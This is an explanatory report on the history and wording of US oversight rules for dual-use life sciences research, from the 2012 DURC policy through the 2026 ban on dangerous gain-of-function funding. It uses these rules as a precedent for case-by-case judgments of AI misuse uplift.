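# Dual-use research of concern review as a precedent for judging AI misuse uplift case by case

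## What dual-use research review is and why it bears on AI uplift

Dual-use research is scientific work done for a legitimate purpose that others could use to cause harm. A study of how an influenza virus adapts to mammals can show public health officials which mutations to watch for, but it could also help someone who wants to make a more dangerous virus. Most of microbiology is dual use in this loose sense, so the United States government reserves its scrutiny for a subset called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. Since 2012 it has relied on scientists, university committees and federal officials to identify the risky work one project at a time.

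People who assess artificial intelligence models now face a similar question. *Uplift* is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with what that person could do without it. An *uplift determination* is a decision about whether a particular model crosses a stated threshold of uplift. AI developers set these thresholds in advance and tie safeguards to them. A university committee and a model evaluation team know different things, but both must predict, before any harm is done, how much a piece of knowledge or a tool would help a wrongdoer. Biologists have been making such predictions for longer, and under several sets of rules.

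### Why reviewers judge each project

A ban would be simpler than case-by-case review, but the usual target is gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (March 2025 edition), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, explains that a broad definition includes work that raises no concern, a narrow one may cover very little, and researchers may interpret the rule in a way that exempts their project. A ban on federal funding could also push the work abroad or into private companies. The briefing cites an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that the private sector accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

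The government used a list only to select projects for review. The policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A project that matched the list did not count as dual-use research of concern (DURC) until reviewers had judged what its results might make possible. ASPR also acknowledges that research off the list may be DURC, and institutions may choose to review it without federal oversight. The list was not especially narrow. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), records that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the HHS agency that funds much of this work, told federal auditors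 that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024.

ASPR says it involves universities because they know their own research better than federal officials do. That is reasonable, but it creates a conflict of interest, since the university that knows a project best also stands to receive the grant.

In July 2026 the U.S. government appeared to switch to a ban. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director presented it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. ASPR's summary, which has the same title as the policy, calls the earlier rules "multiple, complex and subjective" and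 the new one "a single, clear standard."

The ban still seems to rely on subjective judgment. Someone has to decide whether a project carries a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, and whether the consequences for society could be significant. Work that only has the potential to produce such an outcome goes to a federal review body, whose job is to determine that it falls outside the prohibited category. The policy no longer uses a list of agents. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new approach centers on the potential consequences of the research. The ban therefore made case-by-case judgment more consequential and probably increased the number of cases that need it.

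### How the rules developed

A National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink first proposed singling out certain kinds of experiment for review. The government then created an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern, which federal officials largely adopted in 2012.

Pathogens that could cause a pandemic came under a separate set of rules. The Congressional Research Service traces these rules to a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over NIH-funded studies of how H5N1 avian influenza might spread through the air. That dispute and unrelated safety incidents at government laboratories led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to pause funding for some gain-of-function work in October 2014. The 2017 framework set the terms on which agencies could fund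 such work again, but only HHS created a review process under it.

| Date | Document | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | National Research Council ("Fink") report | Proposed review of seven classes of "experiments of concern" |
| 2007 | NSABB proposal | Drafted a definition of DURC and a review that starts with the researcher |
| 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Made funding agencies look for DURC in the work they pay for |
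| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Made research institutions set up their own review committees |
| 2017 | P3CO framework | Added an HHS review, before funding, of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | Unified DURC and pandemic-pathogen policy | Merged the two lines of rules, with effect from 6 May 2025; never took effect |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Called for a replacement within 120 days and a suspension of DGOF funding |
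| 20 July 2026 (released 28 July) | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Barred federal funding of DGOF research and created a single federal review body |

P3CO stands for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight." An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is a pathogen whose transmissibility or virulence was increased, making it likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in humans.

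### Which rules applied between May 2025 and July 2026

The 2024 policy did not come into force. NIH had announced that it would apply the policy from 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May President Trump signed the order that called for its revision or replacement. OSTP had 120 days to produce a new text but took 441 days.

The interim position on DGOF research was reasonably clear. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its plan for the 2024 policy, adopted the executive order's definitions and stopped accepting applications for DGOF work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In a second notice on 18 June, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH terminated support for DGOF projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight, suspended the rest, ruled out exceptions, and gave its grantees until 30 June to search their own projects for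 cases it had missed.

It was uncertain whether the older policies still applied to everything else that DURC and P3CO review had covered. In March 2025, when only a general freeze on new regulations threatened the 2024 policy, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the older pandemic-pathogen rules would still apply in the meantime. The July edition of the same briefing, published after the order, called it "unclear" whether the older policies still governed. In January 2026, GAO described the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents as rules in operation, although it had reviewed agency websites before the order. The 2026 policy also names all three among the texts whose oversight it replaces, which suggests they had not already lapsed. The older review most likely continued by default for work outside the suspension.

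In June 2025, the University of Michigan told its faculty to screen for DGOF research with a self-assessment form based on the categories of the 2024 policy, while Harvard Medical School advised its researchers that the order superseded implementation of that policy.

The interim period continued after the new policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. The wider suspension lifts only when agencies have issued their guidance and the federal review body exists. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up that body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which then have until 16 January 2027 to establish their committees. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026)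 therefore gives mid-November as the policy's effective date.

### Who decides

A project begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads it and applies for the money. A committee at the institution, the institutional review entity (IRE), has at least five members and weighs the risks of the work against its benefits. Under the 2014 policy, a university could give this job to all or part of its existing biosafety committee. The funding agency, such as NIH, runs its own checks and decides whether to fund the project. The most worrying cases also go to a federal review group, which is a panel at HHS under the 2017 framework and the Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB), with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, under the 2026 policy.

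A *referral* is a decision by a researcher, an institution or an agency that a project must go to another reviewer. A project that nobody refers gets no further review, however good the later reviewers are.

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 is meant to tighten this step. Principal investigators must attest in writing whether their proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research, an official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the attestation for every proposal it is considering. For potential DGOF work, the IRE and the investigator prepare a full risk-benefit assessment. The ITPRB should give a recommendation on that assessment within 90 days where practicable, but the agency makes the final decision.

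The ITPRB may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of each year's negative attestations, in which a researcher answered no. Reviewers who see only the projects that someone has already flagged cannot learn how many dangerous ones were missed, and a random sample of the negatives is about the only way to estimate that number.

### Consistency and accuracy

None of these rules covers how to judge an AI model's uplift. Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research, including the development of software that could design new biological agents, is exempt from the funding ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the dangerous agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will also convene a group under the policy to monitor developments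 where biology and AI meet. Experience with reviewing biological research is therefore relevant to AI by analogy, because reviewers make a similar kind of forecast.

Some researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service doubt that a risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function work can be reliable at all, because data are missing, assessors have to make assumptions about future events, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others reply that scientists in many fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. Both groups may be right, because an unreliable assessment can still be worth making, though it helps to know in what way it is unreliable.

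*Consistency* is how often different reviewers, or the same reviewers at different times, give similar cases the same answer. *Accuracy* is how often the answer is right. Suppose two reviewers each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 100 projects and disagree about 30 of them. If every project has a right answer, one reviewer must be wrong on each of those 30, so at least 30 of their 200 verdicts are wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least 15 percent, half their rate of disagreement. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the error rate is low. A committee that clears every project is perfectly consistent, and two committees that learned the same mistake from the same guidance will agree with each other.

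The accuracy of reviewers' decisions matters most, but almost nobody can measure it. GAO found no incident, illness, outbreak or pandemic in the literature and reports it reviewed that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern, though one of the eight experts it interviewed believed that COVID-19 was such a case "beyond a reasonable doubt." Even a clean record would be weak evidence of good judgment. Serious misuse requires a capable wrongdoer as well as a useful result, and such people are rare, so years could pass without a disaster even if the committees were judging badly. When reviewers do stop or alter a project, nobody finds out what the original version would have led to.

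Informed people disagree even about the benefits, which lie partly in the past. Four of GAO's eight experts thought that this kind of research had helped lead to vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four did not. GAO picked half of the panel to cover a range of views, so the even split doesn't measure opinion across the field. It does show that experienced people can disagree sharply about what past research achieved, and a reviewer has to estimate both benefit and harm before the work begins.

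Consistency is easier to check than accuracy, since it takes only two reviewers and one case, but federal officials have been slow to pursue it. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that agencies would identify research on ePPPs consistently. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted. The 2026 policy lets OSTP and other agencies review a subset of studies from time to time to see whether funders apply the rules the same way. The closest the policy comes to testing accuracy is its audit of negative attestations, in which an auditor can only compare one judgment with another.

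## How the policies define research that could be "directly misapplied"

Reviewers can disagree about a project because they expect different results from it or because they read the rule differently. From 2012 the rule was a single sentence, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) contains the version that universities had to apply. A project is DURC if, "based on current understanding," it can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or other results that "could be directly misapplied." The misuse must also pose a "significant threat with broad potential consequences" for at least one of several things: public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, national security or materiel (food, water, equipment and supplies).

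### The 2012 and 2014 definition, phrase by phrase

The words "based on current understanding" limit what a reviewer has to foresee. Reviewers consider what scientists know today about the organism and how someone could use it, so a committee is not at fault for missing a later discovery. But a correct verdict can go out of date. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gives the example of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. In the first months of 2020, almost nobody had immunity to it, and 5.4 percent of the laboratory-confirmed patients reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention died. Officials counted the original strain, under those conditions, as a pathogen with pandemic potential. By May 2024 they no longer counted the virus as one, because vaccines, treatments and earlier infections had changed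 what it could do to a population.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" requires a reviewer to decide whether the experiment will plausibly yield the worrying result before asking what anyone could do with it. The 2012 and 2014 policies did not define the phrase, and GAO later faulted the same phrase in the 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens as too vague for agencies to apply consistently. The first definition, in 2024, covers outcomes that scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect "with a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

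The U.S. Government guidance explains that definition phrase by phrase. The outcome does not have to be the most likely one or have a better than even chance of occurring. For example, if experts think that an experiment on pandemic influenza will probably weaken the virus but might make it spread more easily, the project still needs federal review, because the less likely result has a real chance of occurring and would be very serious. The guidance also notes that several experts usually judge better than one, but it doesn't require the principal investigator to consult any. The investigator, who wants to run the experiment, should instead consider the range of assessments that other experts would probably make and report a judgment based on it.

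The definition sets no numerical threshold. A reviewer who draws the line at a 2 percent chance and one who draws it at 20 percent could both claim to follow it, and they would disagree about every project in between.

The word "directly" is even harder to interpret. It comes from the definition proposed in 2007 by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which covered results that others could directly misapply to pose a threat. The board wanted a label for the small part of dual-use research with the greatest potential for misuse. "Directly" helped keep the label narrow, because nearly any finding in microbiology could contribute to a weapon if enough further research followed. The word most naturally means that the result must be usable more or less as it stands.

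Federal officials adopted the word "directly" without defining it. The February 2013 draft of the *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* defines "dual use research," "institution" and "life sciences," but not "directly." The Office of Science and Technology Policy then received 38 comments from 27 organisations and individuals. In response, it added definitions of "to certify" and "principal investigator" and revised two others. It also issued a companion guide to help institutions identify DURC, but made its use voluntary.

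Whether research can be directly misapplied depends on who is misapplying it. A paper on how a virus escapes immunity might be immediately useful to a well-equipped laboratory but useless to a person who has never grown a virus. The definition doesn't specify who the misuser is, so each reviewer has to decide whom to imagine. A reviewer who pictures a state weapons program will find many more results directly usable than one who pictures a lone amateur. People who set uplift thresholds for AI models face the same choice, and they can avoid some of the confusion by specifying the user's skill and resources.

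The potential harm must be both serious (a "significant threat") and widespread ("broad potential consequences"). A result that could help someone poison a single household could lead to grave harm, but not to broad consequences. The 2014 notice says DURC merits attention "due to the magnitude of the potential consequences" of misuse, but it gives no unit for magnitude, such as deaths or economic loss. A committee can easily decide that a smallpox outbreak qualifies, but the wording gives less guidance on a livestock disease that would ruin farmers in one region and leave everyone else unaffected.

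The definition does not require an estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt misuse, since it is enough that the result "could" be misapplied. It also does not require a comparison with what a wrongdoer could already find elsewhere, although an uplift determination depends on one. A committee could therefore decide that research was DURC even if it added only a little to published knowledge, while an AI evaluator would have to report the same small addition as low uplift.

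### The filter of fifteen agents and seven effects

Most researchers never had to interpret these phrases, because a project was assessed against them only if it met two conditions. It had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, and it had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects.

The U.S. Government's 2013 draft contains both lists. Eight of the 15 agents are viruses: highly pathogenic avian influenza, Ebola, Marburg, foot-and-mouth disease, rinderpest (a cattle plague), the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and variola major and variola minor, which both cause smallpox. Six are bacteria: toxin-producing strains of *Clostridium botulinum* and the species that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis. The remaining agent is botulinum neurotoxin, in any quantity.

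A project met the other half of the filter if it did one of the following:

1. made the agent or toxin more harmful;
2. disrupted immunity or vaccination against it without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. made it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helped it to evade detection;
4. made it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changed which hosts or tissues it infects;
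6. made a host population more susceptible to it;
7. generated or reconstituted an eradicated or extinct agent from the list of 15.

Applying the agent half of the filter is mostly a matter of checking a list, and two biologists will rarely disagree about whether a laboratory is working with *Yersinia pestis*. But the check is crude, because a researcher could make a dangerous change to an unlisted organism and reviewers would never assess the work against the definition. The effects half requires a prediction, but a narrower one than the definition requires, because the reviewer can predict a biological property without considering human intentions.

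During the public comment period, the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked whether it should widen the scope. Of the 18 comments on that question, 11 favored the proposed scope or a smaller one, and seven favored expansion. Eight predicted that expansion would harm research. One institution reported that a wider scope would add no burden; it already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all its work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of laboratory containment. Another comment proposed keeping the seven effects but dropping the list of agents, which is roughly what the government did 13 years later.

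In 2014 the US government kept the scope unchanged, reasoning that institutional review was new to many universities. The final policy applied only to research that directly involved the listed agents in non-attenuated form, meaning strains that scientists had not weakened. Officials had asked about adding work with the agents' genes and computer modeling of their biology, but added neither. They promised to revisit the scope once institutions had some experience with review.

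Classifying research as DURC had modest consequences. The U.S. Government's draft describes DURC status as a sign that work may need additional oversight, and adds that it generally does not mean scientists should refrain from doing or publishing the work. Reviewers mostly weighed benefits after classifying a project, when they decided how to manage it. The exception is the second effect on the list, where a clinical or agricultural justification could keep a project from qualifying as DURC.

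### What the 2024 policy widened

Ten years later, officials expanded both lists and rewrote the test. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sorted research into two categories. Category 1, the successor to DURC, had a list that covered all select agents, which are pathogens and toxins whose possession the federal government regulates. It also covered every pathogen in Risk Group 4, the most hazardous group in NIH's ranking, and most of those in Risk Group 3. For unranked pathogens, federal advice on laboratory containment determined whether they were in scope.

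Officials excluded some Risk Group 3 organisms by name, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. One advantage of a list is that officials can make a disputed exclusion once, in public, and researchers can look it up.

The list of effects grew from seven to nine. Greater virulence and greater toxicity now had separate entries, which also covered conferring virulence on a harmless organism and producing a novel toxin. The policy dropped the exception for clinically justified work on immunity. It also moved the re-creation of extinct pathogens to Category 2, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and extinct or eradicated pathogens with pandemic potential. The policy named the two variola viruses and 1918 influenza as current examples of extinct or eradicated pathogens.

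According to the U.S. Government guidance, the main risk of Category 1 research was that someone would misapply the results, while the main risk of Category 2 research was that a dangerous pathogen would enter the human population, by accident or on purpose. Reviewers could therefore place a project in Category 2 without assuming that anyone would misuse its results.

The DURC definition itself changed from results that could be "directly misapplied" to results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification." This is probably an improvement, because "directly" might refer to the number of steps, the time or the skill required, whereas the new phrase refers to how much someone would have to change. The policy does not define how large a minor change is, however. A change that is minor for a virologist may be impossible for anyone else, and the definition still does not specify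 who would be misapplying the results.

Officials also deleted the word "broad," so that a significant threat needed only "potential consequences." Read literally, the new wording covers harm that is severe but contained. Officials may not have intended to lower the threshold, because the phrase "broad potential consequences" still appears in the guidance on why a change in a pathogen's route of transmission is worrying.

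Early reaction to the 2024 policy was fairly favorable. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with *The New York Times* and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Because the policy never took effect, nobody found out whether committees would have applied it more consistently.

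### The three texts side by side

The table compares the 2024 successor to DURC with the earlier and later definitions. It leaves out Category 2 because that category comes from the separate rules on pandemic pathogens.

| | 2012 and 2014 policies: DURC | 2024 policy: Category 1 | 2026 policy: dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 15 listed agents and toxins | All select agents, Risk Group 4, most of Risk Group 3, some unranked agents | Any biological agent or biologically derived toxin |
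| Effects | Seven | Nine | Seven |
| Likelihood of the effect | "Reasonably anticipated," undefined | "Reasonably anticipated," defined as a "non-trivial likelihood" | The work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" it |
| Link to the harm | "Directly misapplied" | Misapplied "with no, or only minor, modification" | "Could result in" the harm |
| Scale of the harm | "Significant threat with broad potential consequences" | "Significant threat with potential consequences" | "Significant negative societal consequences" |
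| Place of benefits | Mostly after designation | After designation | Inside the definition, by footnote |
| What a positive finding does | Adds oversight | Adds oversight | Rules out federal funding |

The last two rows are related. When the DURC label only brought extra attention, reviewers could apply it first and argue about benefits later. Once a positive finding ends the project's federal funding, there is no later stage, so reviewers have to argue about benefits while deciding whether the research meets the definition.

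### The 2026 definition

The seven outcomes in the U.S. Government's 2026 policy are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2014 policy. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. The 2026 policy also drops the exception for justified work on immunity, and its seventh outcome covers any extinct or eradicated agent, whether or not it was ever listed. The larger difference is in how the policies use these effects. The 2014 policy filtered research by whether it involved a listed agent and could produce one of the seven effects, while the 2026 policy makes the effects half of its definition and no longer has the agent list.

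Because the policy has no list of agents, its scope depends almost entirely on the rest of the definition. Its "biological agent" includes any microorganism able to harm a living organism or spoil food, which covers bread mold. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), points out that institutions must now evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, including work that nobody considered high-risk. Someone who studies bread mold will quickly conclude that the research couldn't be directly misapplied, but must now do so by judging its possible consequences instead of checking a list.

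The phrase "significant negative societal consequences" distinguishes research on smallpox from research on bread mold. The policy defines such a consequence as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. "Substantially" is no more precise than "significant", so the policy's examples are more useful than its definition. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important agricultural commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing, can also add up to a significant consequence.

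The DGOF definition still covers misuse, but only in a subordinate clause, which says that negative effects "could include an information hazard," a term for harm that comes from the spread of true information. A DURC reviewer had to ask what a wrongdoer would do with the results, whereas a DGOF reviewer may count any route to the harm, including a laboratory accident or deliberate misuse of the paper.

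The policy defines one term for likelihood, "has the potential." Research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Officials copied this word for word from the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated."

The definition of DGOF research doesn't use the defined phrase. It refers to a "substantial risk," which the policy doesn't define. The definition of potential DGOF research, the category that a federal body may clear for funding, uses "could potentially result in." The defined phrase appears elsewhere, for instance in the rule on which institutions must create a review committee. It also appears in an instruction to halt funded research that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research," which leaves readers to decide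 how likely research must be to meet a definition that is itself about what could happen.

The terms are probably meant to form a scale. Outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely fall outside the policy, those with a non-trivial likelihood send a project to federal review, and those with a substantial risk put it under the ban. But "substantial risk" has two reasonable readings, which can lead to different decisions from the same forecast. If it means a high probability, the influenza experiment from the 2024 guidance goes to review, because experts expect the virus to become weaker. If it means probability combined with severity, as it usually does in risk assessment, even a modest chance of a more transmissible pandemic virus may be a substantial risk, in which case the government cannot fund the work.

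Even the purpose of review is uncertain. The policy permits funding of potential DGOF research once the federal body has reviewed it, but it defines a risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Perhaps investigators are meant to redesign an experiment until it no longer has the potential that brought it to review. The approved project would then differ from the one the committee first examined, and might be less informative.

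### Benefits in a footnote

A footnote to the phrase about societal consequences says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, and that "this potential positive benefit should be weighed against" the possible harm.

Read literally, the footnote makes benefit part of the definition of DGOF research. If two laboratories proposed the same modification to the same virus, one to test a vaccine and the other out of scientific curiosity, only the second proposal would be DGOF. The U.S. Government's summary of the policy supports this reading by describing the prohibited work as posing the highest societal risks "without commensurate benefits." On a stricter reading, the footnote is only a reminder to consider countermeasures when assessing potential DGOF research, and work that meets the definition is DGOF whatever its purpose. The policy's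 opening passage fits the stricter reading a little better because it rejects some research "in any circumstance," although it also describes cases in which benefits fail to outweigh risks.

The footnote mentions only medical countermeasures, not disease surveillance or a better understanding of how pathogens evolve, both common justifications for this research. It also does not specify how much benefit offsets how much harm. The written attestation about whether a proposal is DGOF comes before federal review, so the first person who has to weigh benefit against harm is the principal investigator, who knows the work's potential better than anyone but also has the strongest reason to overestimate it.

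### Is it "a single, clear standard"?

Of the two parts of the government's claim, "single" is the easier to defend. One definition replaces the separate tests for DURC and pandemic pathogens, and one federal body will review the difficult cases for every agency. Each funding agency will still write its own guidance, but the Executive Office of the President must approve all of it. Researchers will have fewer sets of rules to reconcile than before, unless the agencies' guidance differs greatly.

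The critics have the better argument on clarity, and they include people who wanted stricter rules. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the "error bars" on how officials could implement the policy run "from too permissive to too restrictive." He had found the 2024 text clearer than its predecessors, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain his reaction. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The wording gives her reason for concern, but it isn't enough to establish the intent behind the policy.

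When the executive order behind the policy appeared in May 2025, several experts warned that its language was vague and overly broad, and that it could curtail studies with low risk and high potential benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The final policy largely kept that language. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that losing this research would weaken the response to outbreaks.

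The suspensions of 2025 relied on the executive order's similar definition and give some idea of how such wording is applied. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The bacterium was not among the 15 agents listed in 2014, and the 2024 policy excluded it from Category 1 by name. Under a test based on outcomes, research on drug resistance in tuberculosis can look like research that confers resistance on a pathogen. Whether it's dangerous depends on the consequences, and according to the article, scientists complain that the language on risks and benefits is too broad for them to judge an experiment in advance.

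There is still a good argument for the broad test. A researcher can avoid a list by choosing an organism that isn't on it, and a list cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's treatment of gray areas for this reason. The virologist, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that no number of lists could cover everything that life sciences research might produce, and that reviewers will still need to think and discuss. But this case for a flexible standard is hard to reconcile with the claim that the standard is already clear.

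Vagueness does more harm under this policy than it did under the old ones. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF work may lose existing federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq also lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. With penalties like these, a cautious scientist will either refer doubtful projects to reviewers or stop proposing them. Referrals would leave a record, but nobody could count the proposals that scientists never wrote.

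The remedy may be to supplement the definition with specific criteria. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from a nonprofit research institute, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision framework for DGOF research, with defined, objective criteria that human experts or AI reviewers could apply. The agencies' forthcoming guidance could settle the meaning of "substantial risk" and the force of the footnote. The 2026 text is simpler than the rules it replaced, but until that guidance appears, it is probably less predictable in the middle range of cases.

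### One experiment under three definitions

In 2018 a team at a Canadian university published its synthesis of horsepox virus, which is related to smallpox virus and which scientists believed was extinct in nature. An American drug company had paid for the work, hoping to develop a vaccine. Critics mainly feared that the publication would show others that they could re-create smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

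No American policy governed the project. The 2014 rules applied to a foreign institution only if it received American federal funds for research within their scope, and this team was privately funded. The 2026 ban also concerns federal funding, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation. But private funding would not have exempted the work at an American university that took federal life sciences money. The 2014 policy required such a university to review research within its scope regardless of who funded it, and the 2026 policy requires it to report privately funded DGOF research every year.

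If an American university with federal grants had proposed the same experiment under the 2014 policy, the review would have ended almost at once, because horsepox is not among the 15 agents. The seventh effect, re-creating an extinct agent, wouldn't have changed this, since it covered only agents on the same list. A committee that chose to apply the definition anyway would have had to decide whether "directly misapplied" referred to the virus or to the knowledge gained from making it. The virus was not an obvious weapon. The knowledge might have helped someone who wanted to make smallpox, but only after further work on a different virus, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as direct.

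The 2024 policy would most likely have produced the same formal answer. Horsepox is neither a select agent nor in the higher risk groups, and the policy's examples of extinct pathogens with pandemic potential do not include it. But the U.S. Government encouraged institutions to watch for unlisted research that met the DURC definition, so a conscientious committee might have asked whether the work could be misapplied with "no, or only minor, modification." The definition covers both products and knowledge. Turning horsepox into the smallpox virus would be a major modification, so the product would not meet this criterion, but the knowledge might, because applying the same general approach to smallpox might require only a minor change.

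The project meets the first half of the 2026 policy's definition because it seeks to reconstitute an extinct biological agent and succeeds, so a reviewer doesn't need to estimate a likelihood. The decision then depends on whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The reviewer would have to weigh an information hazard involving smallpox against a possible smallpox vaccine, with only the footnote as a guide.

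The category of potential DGOF research requires a lower likelihood of the biological outcome than DGOF research does, but it keeps the same test of consequences. A project that is certain to re-create an extinct virus is therefore either prohibited, if the consequences could be significant, or outside both categories, if they could not. An investigator who thinks the work "may" meet either definition has to prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's committee, so the committee would at least review a doubtful case. It would then have to decide whether the project was fully eligible for federal money or not eligible at all, based on the question that divided experts when the paper came out.

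## How an institution's committee reaches a determination

A proposal to make horsepox virus would have gone no further than the first check in the 2014 procedure, so another project shows the later steps better. Suppose a microbiologist at an American university has a federal grant to study why some plague infections respond poorly to a standard antibiotic, and part of her work might produce a strain that is harder to treat. The plague bacterium is on the list of 15 agents, and resistance to a useful treatment is on the list of seven effects. The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) set out what she, her university and the funding agency had to do next.

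### From the investigator to the funding agency

The microbiologist had to notify the institutional review entity (IRE) as soon as her research involved a listed agent, whether or not she thought the work was dangerous. She also had to state which of the seven effects, if any, she expected. If the committee cleared the project and she later saw an unexpected effect, or came to think the work might be DURC, she had to return to it.

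Under the draft policy, investigators would report only the agent, and the committee would assess the effects. The Office of Science and Technology Policy received 14 comments on whether investigators should assess the effects as well. Nine favored the idea, and two institutions that already worked this way said it improved compliance and showed them who needed training. Four opposed it, saying that the judgment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise to make it. Under the final policy, the investigator made an initial assessment before the committee made the final determination.

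The committee confirmed that the research involved a listed agent and then reviewed the principal investigator's assessment. If it found that none of the seven effects applied, the review ended, and the university did not have to tell the funding agency. If it found that at least one applied, the committee assessed the risks of misuse and decided whether the research met the DURC definition. The university then had 30 days to report the decision, even if the research did not meet the definition.

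Whether or not the committee found the project to be DURC, the university's report named the grant, the investigator and the agent, and explained why one of the effects applied. The university also had to describe the basis for the finding only if the committee had found the project to be DURC. A committee could therefore clear the plague project without explaining its reasoning to anyone outside the university, although wrongly clearing a project is more dangerous than wrongly labeling it DURC.

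If the committee decided the project was DURC, the microbiologist could not do the work until she had an approved risk mitigation plan. The committee identified the expected benefits, considered them alongside the risks, and drafted the plan with her and the funding agency. The plan covered how she would conduct the research and communicate the results.

| Action | Who was responsible | Deadline in the 2014 policy |
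|---|---|---|
| Report research with a listed agent and effect, and whether it is DURC | Institution | 30 days after the review |
| Submit a draft risk mitigation plan | Institution | 90 days after the DURC determination |
| Give a first response to the draft | Funding agency | 30 days after receipt |
| Finalize the plan | Funding agency | 60 days after receipt |
| Review the plan | IRE | At least once a year |
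| Report a change in the plan or in the project's DURC status | Institution | 30 days |
| Report non-compliance | Institution | 30 days |

If the university and the agency both took all the time allowed, 150 days would pass between the determination and the approved plan. The policy set no deadline for the committee's review, so the full delay could be longer. Five idle months are a serious loss for a laboratory with a grant of a few years, so the investigator had good reason to hope the committee would decide that the work was not dual-use research of concern.

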